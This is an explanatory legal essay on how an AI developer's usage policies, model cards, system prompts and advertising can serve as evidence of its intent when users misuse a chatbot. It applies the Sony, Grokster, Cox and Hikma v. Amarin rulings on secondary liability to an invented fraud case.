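# Stated Intended Use as Evidence of a General-Purpose AI Developer's Intent

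## What developers say about intended use and what intent means in law

A general-purpose AI model is built for many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and explaining leases. Developers describe what their models are for in usage policies, which list permitted and forbidden uses; model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits; system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message; and advertising. Whatever a developer says in any of these places about what its model is for, or not for, is its stated intended use. When someone misuses the model, meaning they use it for a harmful or unlawful purpose, that statement becomes evidence of what the developer wanted to happen, or knew would happen.

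In an invented case, a man uses a chatbot to write messages in the name of a bank, and a retired teacher who believes one of them loses her savings. The man has no money, so she sues the company that developed the chatbot. The company's lawyers quote its usage policy, which bans fraud and impersonation, and its model card, which lists coding and office work as the intended uses. Her lawyers quote an advertisement promising messages in any voice the customer likes, and a line in the system prompt telling the model not to ask users for their reasons. They also quote the usage policy, arguing that a company that explicitly bans impersonation had plainly thought about it.

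### The four kinds of text

The usage policy is the closest of these texts to law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which has governed ChatGPT and the company's other products since 20 November, lists bans that customers "must follow", ranging from weapons development to academic dishonesty and gambling for real money. Anyone who breaks them may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models has a similar list and covers individuals, businesses that build on Claude, and those businesses' customers.

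A ban on a web page is binding only through the contract that a customer accepts at sign-up. OpenAI makes its usage policies part of the contract by incorporating them by reference in its *Education Terms*, the agreement for teachers, and has done the same in its *Business Terms*. The fraudster in the invented case therefore broke a contract with the developer, which entitles the developer to cut him off and is some evidence that it did not want his business. But the teacher signed nothing, and a contract between two parties does not normally take away a third person's right to sue.

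Both companies also write that they monitor use and enforce their rules. That promise is evidence of care if the monitoring works, but if a monitor flags an account and nobody acts, the flag is evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI's policy ends with a changelog that goes back to February 2021 and records business decisions as well as changes of wording. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making outside developers wait for approval of their applications, and two weeks later it dropped registration too, in favour of automated and manual monitoring. A plaintiff could use these changes against OpenAI, along with the sentence "We assume the very best of our users", which is a courtesy on a web page but might sound different to a jury.

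Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. Their main worry was bias. Commercial face recognition had made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document that would have warned them. One part of the record, "Intended Use", listed the main uses, the main users and the "out-of-scope" uses. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope entry. Its sample wordings, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one), concern accuracy rather than crime. The two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Still, Mitchell and colleagues foresaw that people affected by a model might use the card "to pursue remedies".

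The intended-use entry is easy to fill in for a smile detector, but it is hard to fill in narrowly for a general-purpose model, and developers mostly do not try. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, lists the suggested uses as "agentic workflows, coding tasks, and multi-week enterprise processes", where "agentic" means that the model carries out many steps on its own. That description would also cover a fraudulent mailing. To find the acceptable uses, a reader has to follow cross-references to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), then to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), and finally to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). There Google names the systems that nobody should build the model into, including systems for illicit or misleading activities. The intended-use entry of that same card opens with advertising,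 calling the model "our most intelligent and adaptive model yet". Descriptions this broad prove little for either side, because the teacher could not use them to show that a developer wanted fraud, and the developer could not use them to show that it had planned for a limited set of uses.

For years, developers chose whether to publish their models' intended uses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose appropriate and inappropriate uses of its models. Fortune (2025) recalled that promise the following spring, after Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, no later than the day of release. A model card satisfies this requirement. The law sets no standard for how specific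 the stated uses must be. It bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, so the ban does not cover a flattering statement about everyday uses.

A developer writes its usage policy for customers and its system prompt for the model. The system prompt is conduct as well as speech because it helps control the product, and changing a line of it changes what users get. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the text supplies current information and "encourages certain behaviors". In the prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 5, "Claude defaults to helping" and declines only where help would create a "concrete, specific risk of serious harm". The teacher's lawyers would quote that passage, and the company's lawyers would cite the rules on refusal that immediately follow it.

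Changes to a system prompt can be as informative as its contents. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 with the one before it. He found a new paragraph against helping anyone make illegal drugs, and a long new section against reproducing lyrics, even when the user claims to have written the song. The lyrics section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later fix like this to prove that the earlier product was defective or its maker at fault, since makers might otherwise hesitate to repair their products. The fix can be used for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible when the company denies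 it.

A model may also ignore an instruction, so records of what the model did will usually be stronger evidence. Outsiders see only part of the text. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search off. Willison concluded, partly from the model's description of its instructions, that Anthropic has not published further blocks for particular tools and features.

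Advertising is the text most likely to hurt a developer, because in it the company invites people to do something. Most of it is too vague to matter. Anthropic's *Release notes* for September 2026 describe two new models as "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work". American courts call such claims puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable buyer takes as statements of fact. An advertisement that names a use matters more, and one that names or hints at an unlawful use is about the best evidence of intent that a plaintiff can find outside the company's internal email.

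### Intent and its neighbours

Lawyers grade blame by state of mind, and intent is the most serious grade. Intent means aiming at a result. The developer in the invented case would have intended fraud if it had built the chatbot for fraudsters and sold it to them on a criminal forum. Knowledge means being aware of the result without necessarily wanting it. The company would have knowledge if its security staff saw an account sending thousands of messages in a bank's name, understood that this was fraud, and left the account open. Recklessness means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. The company would be reckless if testers reported that the model would write a convincing bank message for anyone who asked, and managers released it unchanged. Negligence doesn't require awareness. The company would be negligent if it never tested for fraud and a reasonably careful company would have.

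In practice the grades of intent overlap. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, generally treats people as intending harm if they are substantially certain it will follow. Every developer of a popular chatbot knows that some of its users are criminals. The outcome of a case can depend on whether that general awareness is enough or the company must know about a particular user and his messages.

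A company's intent is that of the people who run it. They rarely announce a bad motive, so courts infer intent from what they say and do. A stated intended use is useful evidence because it is the company's own account of its purpose, but suspect because the company chose the wording with lawyers' help.

The man, not the company, set out to deceive the teacher, so she is suing the company for secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for someone else's wrong. American courts have a rule that favours the company, called the staple-article rule. Under this rule, selling a product with substantial lawful uses does not by itself prove that the seller intends the unlawful ones. The Supreme Court borrowed it from patent law in 1984 to protect Sony's video recorder. The teacher's case is helped by another rule, inducement, which is liability for encouraging others to break the law. A plaintiff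 shows inducement through clear statements or other active steps. The Court applied it in 2005 to Grokster, a company whose software people used to swap music and films without paying.

She could also claim that the product has a design defect, which doesn't depend on the maker's intent. Courts judge a design by the product's risks and the safer alternatives, and the maker may even have to design against foreseeable misuse.

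Inducement depends on what the developer intended, while design defect depends on whether the product was reasonably safe. A usage policy therefore helps the developer much more against a claim of inducement. If the teacher has to prove that the company encouraged fraud, a ban on fraud that the company sincerely enforces is a strong answer. If she has to prove a defect, the ban is at most a warning, and she can reply that a filter would have cost little. Under the European Union's AI Act, many of the provider's duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", which is whatever the provider specifies in its own instructions, sales material and technical documents.

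### Builders, Section 230 and the first ruling

The company a user deals with often did not develop the model. A bank or a games studio pays for access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and builds its own product on the model, with its own system prompt and advertisements. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own Claude apps and not to the API. One chatbot can therefore have two stated intended uses, and the product builder's may be narrower or much less reputable than the model developer's.

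Developers use contracts to shift responsibility to builders. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make people who build customised versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for their instructions and the resulting output. But that clause begins "As between you and OpenAI", so it only settles which of the two bears the cost, and an injured third party can still sue both. Anthropic requires builders to disclose that a public-facing chatbot is an AI, and to have a qualified person review certain medical, legal and financial recommendations before anyone relies on them. Such conditions are evidence of care, but a plaintiff can also ask whether the developer ever checked that builders met them.

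Internet companies that are sued often invoke Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, which bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a forum user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but not the forum. The section also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. Congress was reacting to a 1995 ruling in which a New York court held Prodigy, an early online service, to be the publisher of its users' posts, partly because Prodigy had advertised its control over its message boards and issued content guidelines. Congress wanted companies to be able to write such rules without having them used against the company in court.

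Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it creates, even in part. Whether it covers a chatbot's output is disputed, because the user supplies the request but the model generates the words. The law also does not affect intellectual property law, so it gives a developer no defense in a copyright suit.

Many rulings on AI developers decide a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant asks the judge to end the case before the two sides have to exchange documents. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim. If the teacher survives the motion, nobody has yet found that the developer intended anything, or even that the messages came from its chatbot. If she loses, the judge has held that her allegations, even taken as true, include too few facts to make a plausible claim or give her no claim in law. Public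 texts are unusually important at this stage because she has not seen the company's test results or internal messages, so she has to base her allegations about its state of mind largely on what it chose to publish.

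## Sony, Grokster and Cox on tools that customers use to copy

The Supreme Court has worked out mostly in copyright cases how far a company's own words can prove its intent. The Copyright Act gives owners control over copying and public performance, and anyone who does either without permission or a legal exception infringes. The Act does not make anyone liable for another person's infringement. The Court created that liability by borrowing from patent law and from the common law, the rules that judges build up by deciding cases. Its three main decisions on the subject concern a video recorder (1984), file-sharing software (2005) and an internet provider (2026).

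### Ben Hur and the video recorder

The oldest precedent is a 1911 Supreme Court case about a silent film. The Kalem Company filmed scenes from the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the prints to wholesalers, and theatres showed them to paying audiences. Kalem argued that it had only sold film. Justice Holmes, writing for the Court, conceded that an ordinary sale can raise "nice questions" about when a seller becomes an accomplice. A seller of spirits does not become one through "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" that the buyer plans something illegal. But Kalem had advertised "Positively the Most Superb Moving Picture Spectacle Ever Produced in America", so Holmes concluded that it had "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the unlawful performances.

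Kalem had also pointed out that a buyer could lawfully show the film privately at home. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, quotes the appeals court's answer that this lawful use only obliged the novel's owners to prove that Kalem promoted the unlawful use, which they did with its advertisements.

Universal and Disney relied on Kalem when they sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They sought damages and a ban on sales, but nothing from the people who taped their programmes. They argued that Sony had supplied the means of copying and encouraged it through advertisements, which urged buyers to "record favorite shows" and "build a library". In the Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), Justice Stevens called their reading of Kalem a "gross generalization". Kalem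 had supplied the infringing work itself, while Sony supplied a machine that could copy anything on television, including programmes whose owners did not object to taping. The trial judge had also found no evidence that the advertisements influenced any of the copying that witnesses described. In 2005 the Court added that neither slogan necessarily described infringement.

The one remaining ground for blaming Sony was that it had sold recorders knowing that some buyers would infringe. Stevens found no copyright precedent for liability on that basis, so he turned to patent law. Section 271(c) of the Patent Act makes a seller liable for supplying a component that the seller knows to be specially made for infringing a patent, but exempts "a staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". Both rules depend on inferring the seller's intent from the sale. That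 inference is sound when an article is "good for nothing else" but infringement, in the words of an old patent ruling, but very little can be inferred when the article has other real uses. Making the seller liable anyway would also let patent owners control the trade in goods that their patents do not cover.

Stevens applied this staple-article rule to copying equipment, and held that a recorder "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". He did not make clear how much lawful use is substantial. Ochoa points out that Stevens worded the test in three ways in three consecutive sentences, none of which matches the patent statute. Stevens declined to set a figure because one use met the test on any reading. Most people who owned a recorder used it for time-shifting, which meant taping a programme to watch it once, later. The professional sports leagues testified that they did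 not mind, and so did Fred Rogers, the presenter of a children's programme. Even when a copyright holder did object, the Court held that taping at home for this purpose was fair use, an exception in copyright law for some unlicensed copying. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of what was on television, and a ban would have made the decision for all the other copyright holders.

Sony won narrowly. According to Ochoa, the justices first voted 5–4 against the company, but the result changed after Justice O'Connor had second thoughts and the Court heard the case again.

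Stevens also distinguished older cases in which the defendant had an "ongoing relationship" with the infringer and could control the infringer's conduct. Sony's only contact with its customers came "at the moment of sale". A developer that publishes a model for people to download and run on their own computers is in much the same position as Sony, while one that runs a chatbot on its own servers deals with users every time they type a request.

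### Grokster and the proof of a bad purpose

The defendants in the 2005 case, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away software that let users copy files directly from one another's computers. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of its users' music files. After record companies sued, the courts ordered Napster to keep infringing files out, and it shut down because it could not comply. Grokster and StreamCast had no central index, so they could not see which files people were copying. Their software had lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare's plays or songs that musicians gave away, but a statistician working for the film studios and record companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted.

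In *Grokster*, Justice Souter's opinion for the Supreme Court held that *Sony* bars courts from inferring a guilty purpose merely from the design or sale of a product with substantial lawful uses. Courts may still consider other evidence of purpose. The appeals court had read *Sony* more broadly, as protecting a company whose product had substantial lawful uses unless it knew of specific infringements and failed to act on them.

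Souter then adopted the inducement rule, again from patent law. A company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for its users' infringement. The plaintiff must show that object through "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement" and prove that users did infringe. Souter wrote that knowing customers infringe is not enough, and neither are ordinary parts of doing business such as technical support and product updates.

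The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. The most important was that both companies had tried to attract Napster's former users. StreamCast told potential advertisers that it was "similar to what Napster was". In a draft advertisement, it noted that Napster would soon charge a fee and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" Grokster inserted codes into its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find Grokster, and it sent users a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted music. Both companies also helped users who wrote in with questions about playing copyrighted films. Grokster's founder said he often had not read those emails in full.

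The Court relied on StreamCast's draft advertisements as evidence of the company's purposes, although nobody proved that StreamCast ever released them. An advertisement matters to an inducement claim mainly as an admission of the defendant's purpose. Under this reasoning, a plaintiff can use a sales pitch, a list of search terms or a rejected slogan against a developer even if its published usage policy is unobjectionable.

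The Court's other evidence was weaker. Neither company had tried to filter out infringing material or otherwise reduce infringement. StreamCast had turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and had blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring. Grokster had apparently emailed warnings to users after copyright owners complained, but it "never blocked anyone", and the warnings did not help its case given the rest of the record. Both companies earned their money from advertisements on users' screens, so they earned more when people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. Souter wrote that this alone would not justify inferring unlawful intent, presumably because almost every business earns more when people use its product more.

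In footnote 12, he put a similar limit on the use of missing filters as evidence. Without other evidence of intent, a court cannot find a company liable "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement", provided that the product has substantial lawful uses. Otherwise a duty to build filters would replace the protection that *Sony* gave. A missing filter can therefore only strengthen a case that already has some proof of purpose. In the retired teacher's suit, she could not show inducement merely by proving that the developer had no fraud filter, however cheap one would have been, and would first need evidence like StreamCast's drafts.

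The justices overturned a ruling that had ended the case in the companies' favour and sent the case back to the lower courts, without finally deciding whether either company was liable. They disagreed about whether *Sony* protected the companies from the separate claim based only on distributing the software. Justice Ginsburg, with two colleagues, thought the evidence of lawful use too weak to settle the point without a trial. Justice Breyer objected that demanding detailed proof of lawful uses would expose inventors "in the garage, the dorm room" to long trials and ruinous damages, which could then reach $30,000 for each work infringed, and more if the infringement was wilful. His objection is also a good argument for intent rules generally, because a company can know in advance whether it is encouraging crime but cannot easily predict how a judge will weigh its product's good and bad uses.

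### Cox and the thirteen strikes

For decades the lower courts applied a broader rule, which a federal appeals court had stated in 1971. Under that rule, anyone who induces infringement is liable, and so is anyone who knows of it and "materially contributes" to it. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects internet companies from damages for their users' infringement if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that the company has "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. A provider that received complaints about a customer therefore had good reason to act on them.

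Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of American homes and businesses. In 2013 and 2014 Sony and other record labels sent it more than 163,000 notices, each linking an internet address on its network to alleged file-sharing. Sony by then owned a large music business, and this time it was the one suing over other people's copying. Cox's contracts banned infringement, and it enforced the ban through a 13-strike policy, which Eric Goldman's blog describes in *Cox Loses DMCA Safe Harbor but Gets a New Trial* (2018). Cox did nothing about the first notice and sent warning emails after the second to the seventh. After the eighth and ninth it limited the customer to a single warning page, and the customer could restore full service by clicking an acknowledgement. After the tenth and eleventh the customer had to telephone a technician. Termination was possible only at the end of the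 process.

In two years Cox terminated 32 customers for repeat infringement. Over the same period it disconnected hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

The staff's emails were more damaging to Cox than the numbers. The law firm Miller Johnson (2025) quotes two of them, "F the dmca!!!" and "[w]e need the customers", and adds that Cox capped the number of notices it handled and deleted two-thirds of them without acting on them. *Cox Communications Makes Its Mark as the First Major Cable Provider*, by the law firm Sunstein, reports that a Cox email in an earlier suit by the music publisher BMG described reactivating terminated customers as an "unwritten semi-policy".

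Cox lost its DMCA protection in BMG's suit because it had not followed its own policy on terminating subscribers. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, found that Cox's decisions not to terminate served one goal, "not losing revenue from paying subscribers". The judges did not object to the thirteen-strike policy itself, and Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS 2018) noted that they wanted providers to have flexibility in writing their policies. The statute requires a company to implement its policy, so judges look at how the company applied it.

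After Cox lost that protection, the labels still had to prove contributory infringement, which is secondary liability for helping or encouraging an infringer. In 2019 a jury found that they had, and awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, about $1 billion in total. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of contributory infringement but ordered a new trial on the amount. It accepted that intent was necessary and thought the jury had seen enough evidence of it, because Cox knew of specific repeat infringers, expected them to continue, and kept them as customers for their money. *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers’ Infringements*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, mentions one who was paying $317 a month.

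On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, with Justice Thomas writing for seven justices. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports the holding that Cox was not liable because it had not induced its customers to infringe and its service was not "tailored to infringement". Thomas wrote that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a plaintiff can show this intent in only two ways. The first is to show inducement, which means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts, as in Grokster. The second is to show that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses, which is the converse of the older staple-article rule. Knowing that customers infringe does not amount to intent, even when the provider knows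 about a particular customer.

The word "only" changed the law. Earlier decisions had accepted inducement and the lack of lawful uses as ways to prove a case, but lower courts had also used others. Ochoa notes that Thomas cites Justice Ginsburg's *Grokster* opinion for the idea of a tailored service, although she spoke for just three justices and never used the word "tailored". Thomas limited the ways to two mainly because Congress usually writes secondary liability into the statute when it wants it. Congress did so in patent law, and Thomas's two ways match the patent provisions.

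A general-purpose model is very unlikely to count as a service tailored to infringement, since millions of people use such models for ordinary work. A copyright suit over what users do with one would therefore depend mainly on inducement, meaning whether the developer's words and acts encouraged infringement.

### How weak enforcement helped Cox

Cox's written rules and half-hearted discipline counted in its favour. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* (2026), the Court noted the contractual ban on infringement and the measures Cox had taken. Thomas found no evidence that Cox had promoted infringement, and wrote that it had "repeatedly discouraged copyright infringement by sending warnings, suspending services, and terminating accounts". He did not ask whether 32 terminations were a serious response to 163,000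 notices. That question does not matter under his test, because a company that only weakly discourages infringement is still not encouraging it.

Grokster had also sent warnings, but it had courted people who wanted free music, and a few warnings could not outweigh that proof of its purpose. The labels had no such proof against Cox, whose warnings only confirmed a conclusion that the Court would probably have reached without them. A usage policy is therefore useful to a developer unless the developer has advertised an unlawful use.

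The emails got less attention than their language might suggest, though the justices had access to them. The exhibits filed with the Supreme Court (2025) include emails from 2010 and 2012 about customers whom Cox had terminated over DMCA complaints. At the argument in December, the labels' lawyer, Paul Clement, warned that a ruling for Cox would let providers throw notices in the trash while employees "say 'F the DMCA'", as Complete Music Update (2025) reported. Ochoa's long analysis of the majority's ten-page opinion mentions no discussion of the emails, nor does the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a summary for members of Congress.

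The emails would probably not have changed the result under the majority's test. They show that employees despised a law and wanted to keep paying customers, but not that they wanted customers to infringe. The Fourth Circuit had found that Cox would have collected the same monthly fees if all of its customers had stopped infringing. StreamCast's internal messages, by contrast, set out a plan to attract infringers. The law firm Mintz, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability* (2026), concludes that evidence of internal disputes over enforcement, the number of notices or a wish for revenue "will not substitute for proof of intent".

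In *Grokster* the Court treated StreamCast's drafts as evidence whether or not anyone outside the company had seen them. In *Cox* it defined inducement as encouragement through specific acts. An email in which a manager hopes that customers will infringe would plainly show purpose, but it is less certain that the email would be enough to prove inducement without any outward encouragement.

### The concurrence and the critics

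Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected limiting secondary liability to two routes. She wrote that *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for other kinds of common-law secondary liability. She would have applied aiding and abetting, which requires that the defendant helped the wrongdoer and wanted the wrong to succeed. As elsewhere in tort law, substantial certainty that the harm will follow can sometimes count as that intent.

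Cox was not liable even under this test, because it knew too little about who was infringing. After three notices about a family's house, it would know that someone would probably use the connection to infringe again, but not which family member was responsible, or whether it was a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to universities, hospitals, military bases and smaller internet providers with thousands of users of their own.

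A chatbot developer can know much more than that, because it can see the account, the request and the reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they monitor use. If the developer's security staff had read the fraudulent messages in the teacher's case and left the account open, a judge following Sotomayor might let a jury infer intent. In a copyright case under the majority's rule, the same facts would not be enough.

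Sotomayor also objected that the ruling removed providers' incentive to act against repeat infringers. Congress had offered them protection from liability if they did so, but she wrote that they now face no "realistic probability of secondary liability", whatever they know or do about infringement. Cox's lawyer had agreed at the argument that the DMCA protection would not "do anything at all" if his client won, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* (2026). Thomas replied that the DMCA only creates protections from liability, and that a company can fail to qualify for them without being liable.

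Ochoa thinks the incentive survives for companies that store users' files. Copyright owners can still sue them for direct infringement or for vicarious infringement, which means profiting from infringement that the company could have stopped. Neither claim requires intent, and the DMCA protects against both. Internet access providers face much less risk from either claim, so Sotomayor's complaint is most persuasive about companies like Cox.

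Ochoa mainly criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further involvement with a recorder after selling it. It knew that some buyers would infringe but couldn't know which ones. Cox had a continuing relationship with each customer, and for Ochoa the question was whether it had to end that relationship after learning that a particular customer intended to infringe. Stevens's 1984 opinion in *Sony* supports him, since it distinguished cases with an ongoing relationship. The majority extended the recorder's protection to such a case by replacing *Sony*'s "product" with "service". Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, under which Cox still wins. He considers the loss of internet access a disproportionate penalty for alleged copying.

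In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) make the most useful argument for the ruling, although they concede that the opinion "mischaracterizes precedent" and "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". They defend the result because lower courts had confused the DMCA's conditions for protection with the rules on liability, and because companies can apply the new standard. They also accept the outcome in Sotomayor's most awkward example, where a provider may serve a customer who walks in and announces that he plans to pirate music. They answer that the power company and the shop that sells him a cable may serve him too, and that no court could administer a rule that made all of them accomplices.

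The comparison to a power company answers part of Ochoa's objection, since a power company also has a continuing relationship with its customers. But a power company cannot see what its customers do with the electricity. The comparison fits Cox, which carried data without choosing it, but it fits poorly for a company whose model writes the infringing text itself. Cotropia and Gibson limit their strongest praise to companies that only carry data, and say the position of platforms that host content has yet to be worked out.

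The law professor Laura Heymann, who had co-written a brief in the case, argued in Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) that the Court should have explained the reasons for its rule and prepared lower courts for its consequences. Those courts now have to work out the consequences themselves. Less than two weeks after the decision, the justices threw out a similar ruling against another internet provider, Grande, and told the appeals court to reconsider. The Congressional Research Service expected the decision to make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for users' infringement, and judges have since begun to apply *Cox* in such suits.

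*Cox* interprets copyright law, and its reasoning depends on what Congress did and did not write into the Copyright Act. Trademark law, which protects brand names and logos, still has a much stricter rule from 1982, under which a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa observes that the majority rejected nearly the same standard for copyright without mentioning the trademark one, and he expects defendants to challenge the trademark rule next. For now, the bank whose name the fraudster used might have a better claim against the chatbot's developer than a record label would. The teacher's claim is for fraud, so a court would have to decide whether to apply the Supreme Court's two routes or the common law of aiding and abetting that Sotomayor preferred.

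## Drug labels and gun advertising before the Supreme Court

Two other unanimous Supreme Court decisions show how the justices treat a seller's words in cases outside copyright law. In June 2025 they considered whether American gun manufacturers had helped dealers arm Mexican drug cartels, and in June 2026 whether a drug company had encouraged doctors to infringe a patent. Both plaintiffs relied partly on the seller's public wording, such as product names, labels and press releases, and both lost on a motion to dismiss.

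### Skinny labels and patent inducement

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine, usually sold at a lower price. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wants to sell one can show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is equivalent to the brand instead of running its own clinical trials. It generally has to use the brand's label, which lists the illnesses the FDA has approved the drug to treat. Companies can patent a way of using a drug as well as the drug itself, so a generic maker may be free to sell a medicine for one illness while a patent still covers its use for another. The Act then lets the generic maker seek approval for the unpatented use alone and leave the patented one off its label, creating what is called a "skinny label".

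Leaving a patented use off a generic drug's label does not prevent that use. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label, and under state substitution laws pharmacists routinely supply a generic in place of the brand. A doctor who prescribes the generic for the patented use, or a patient who takes it for that use, may infringe the patent, and the generic maker earns money from the sale. Brand-name drug companies rarely want to sue doctors and patients, so they sue the generic maker for inducing infringement.

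Under Section 271(b) of the Patent Act, anyone who "actively induces infringement of a patent" is liable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for “Skinny Label” Generic Drugs* (2026), the patent owner must prove that someone else infringed, that the defendant took active steps to encourage the infringement, and that the defendant knew of the patent and knew the encouraged acts would infringe it. *Hikma v. Amarin*, decided on 4 June 2026, concerned only the active-steps requirement.

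Amarin sells Vascepa, a drug made from a fatty acid found in fish oil. The FDA approved it in 2012 for severe hypertriglyceridemia, a very high level of certain fats in the blood. Hikma applied to sell a generic version in 2016 and persuaded a court that Amarin's patents on that use were invalid. In 2019, while Hikma's application was pending, the FDA approved Vascepa for a more common use, reducing the risk of heart disease in patients who already take statins. Amarin obtained two patents on the new use. Hikma left the new use off its label, won approval in 2020 and started selling its generic, and Amarin sued.

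### Why the Federal Circuit let Amarin's suit continue

The trial judge dismissed the suit, but in 2024 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, revived it. FDA Law Blog's *Long Live the Skinny Label* (2026) recounts that the appeals judges agreed Hikma's label alone did not encourage infringement. But they thought it "at least plausible that a physician could read" the label, together with Hikma's website and press releases, as encouragement to prescribe the generic for any approved use, including the patented one.

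This was a reasonable reading of the court's own precedents. In a 2021 case against another generic maker, Teva, the Federal Circuit had upheld a jury's finding of inducement that rested partly on press releases calling the product a "generic equivalent". Skinny-label disputes also tend to arise before the FDA has approved the generic, when a court has only the proposed label to examine. Law360's *The Fed. Circ. In June* (2024) explains that the judges saw Hikma differently because its product was already on the market and the company had made statements about the product after approval. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Says Generic’s Public Statements Make Induced Infringement Claims Plausible* (2024) leads with the judges' advice to generic makers that "clarity and consistency" in their communications might be essential to avoid liability.

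The advice made a company responsible for the most incriminating meaning a reader could find in its words, and Justice Jackson's opinion for the Supreme Court explicitly rejected that approach. She distinguished statements "designed to stimulate" infringement, which count as inducement, from the much larger class of statements that merely could stimulate it. A complaint must also give the judge a reason to rule out any "obvious alternative explanation" for what the defendant did.

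### Hikma's texts, one by one

*Hikma v. Amarin* (2026), the law firm Cooley's guide to the opinion, sets out each text in Amarin's complaint and the Court's answer to it.

Amarin complained that Hikma's label omitted a warning and still described a study in which some patients were taking statins. The warning, which appeared on Vascepa's original label, said that the drug's effect on heart disease had not been determined. Amarin deleted it after the 2019 approval, and Hikma did too. Jackson explained that the law required Hikma to copy Amarin's label except for the patented use. In any case, the missing warning was an omission, and the Court held that "mere omissions, inactions, or nonfeasance" are not active steps.

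The patient leaflet warned of side effects in "people who have heart (cardiovascular) disease", the group that Amarin's new patents concerned. It also told patients that doctors sometimes prescribe medicines for purposes the leaflet does not list. Under Amarin's theory, this safety warning and standard disclaimer hinted at the patented use, but Justice Jackson called them "implausibly roundabout ways to induce" infringement.

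Hikma's website listed the drug under "hypertriglyceridemia", without the word "severe", which covers more patients than the FDA had approved it for. The Court compared this to calling a leukemia drug a "cancer drug". The site also gave the product's "AB" rating, the FDA's code for a generic that is equivalent to the brand. Spencer Fane's *U.S. Supreme Court Reinstates Skinny Labeling Induced Infringement Standard* points out that the rating covers only the conditions on the generic's own label, which in this case excluded the patented use. The website added that the generic was "indicated for fewer than all approved indications" of the brand. JD Supra's *More Skinny-Label Drama or Just Your "Run-Of-The-Mill" Induced Infringement Case?* notes that this line appeared in small lettering. The Court still thought that it cancelled any suggestion of deliberate promotion.

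The press releases were Amarin's best evidence, since no regulation dictated their wording. They called the product "generic Vascepa" without mentioning that the FDA had approved it for one use only, and they quoted Vascepa's total sales, most of which presumably came from the more common, patented use. The Court saw "generic Vascepa" as a truthful description that followed normal industry practice. Jackson wrote that treating compliance with the law and trade custom as evidence of wrongdoing would put generic makers "between a rock and a hard place". For the sales figures to encourage infringement, a doctor would have had to read the press release, work out that the total covered both uses, and take it as advice on what to prescribe. The Court found this possible but not plausible and called the figures "the vaguest of 'vague' statements".

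The Court rejected Hikma's argument that inducement must be express, so a seller can induce infringement without saying "infringe this patent". Inducement can be implicit, provided that it is affirmative and "clear" to the relevant audience. How readers understand a statement therefore still matters. It is no longer enough that some doctor might take a sentence as encouragement, but a hint that doctors would plainly recognise could be enough if the company intended it.

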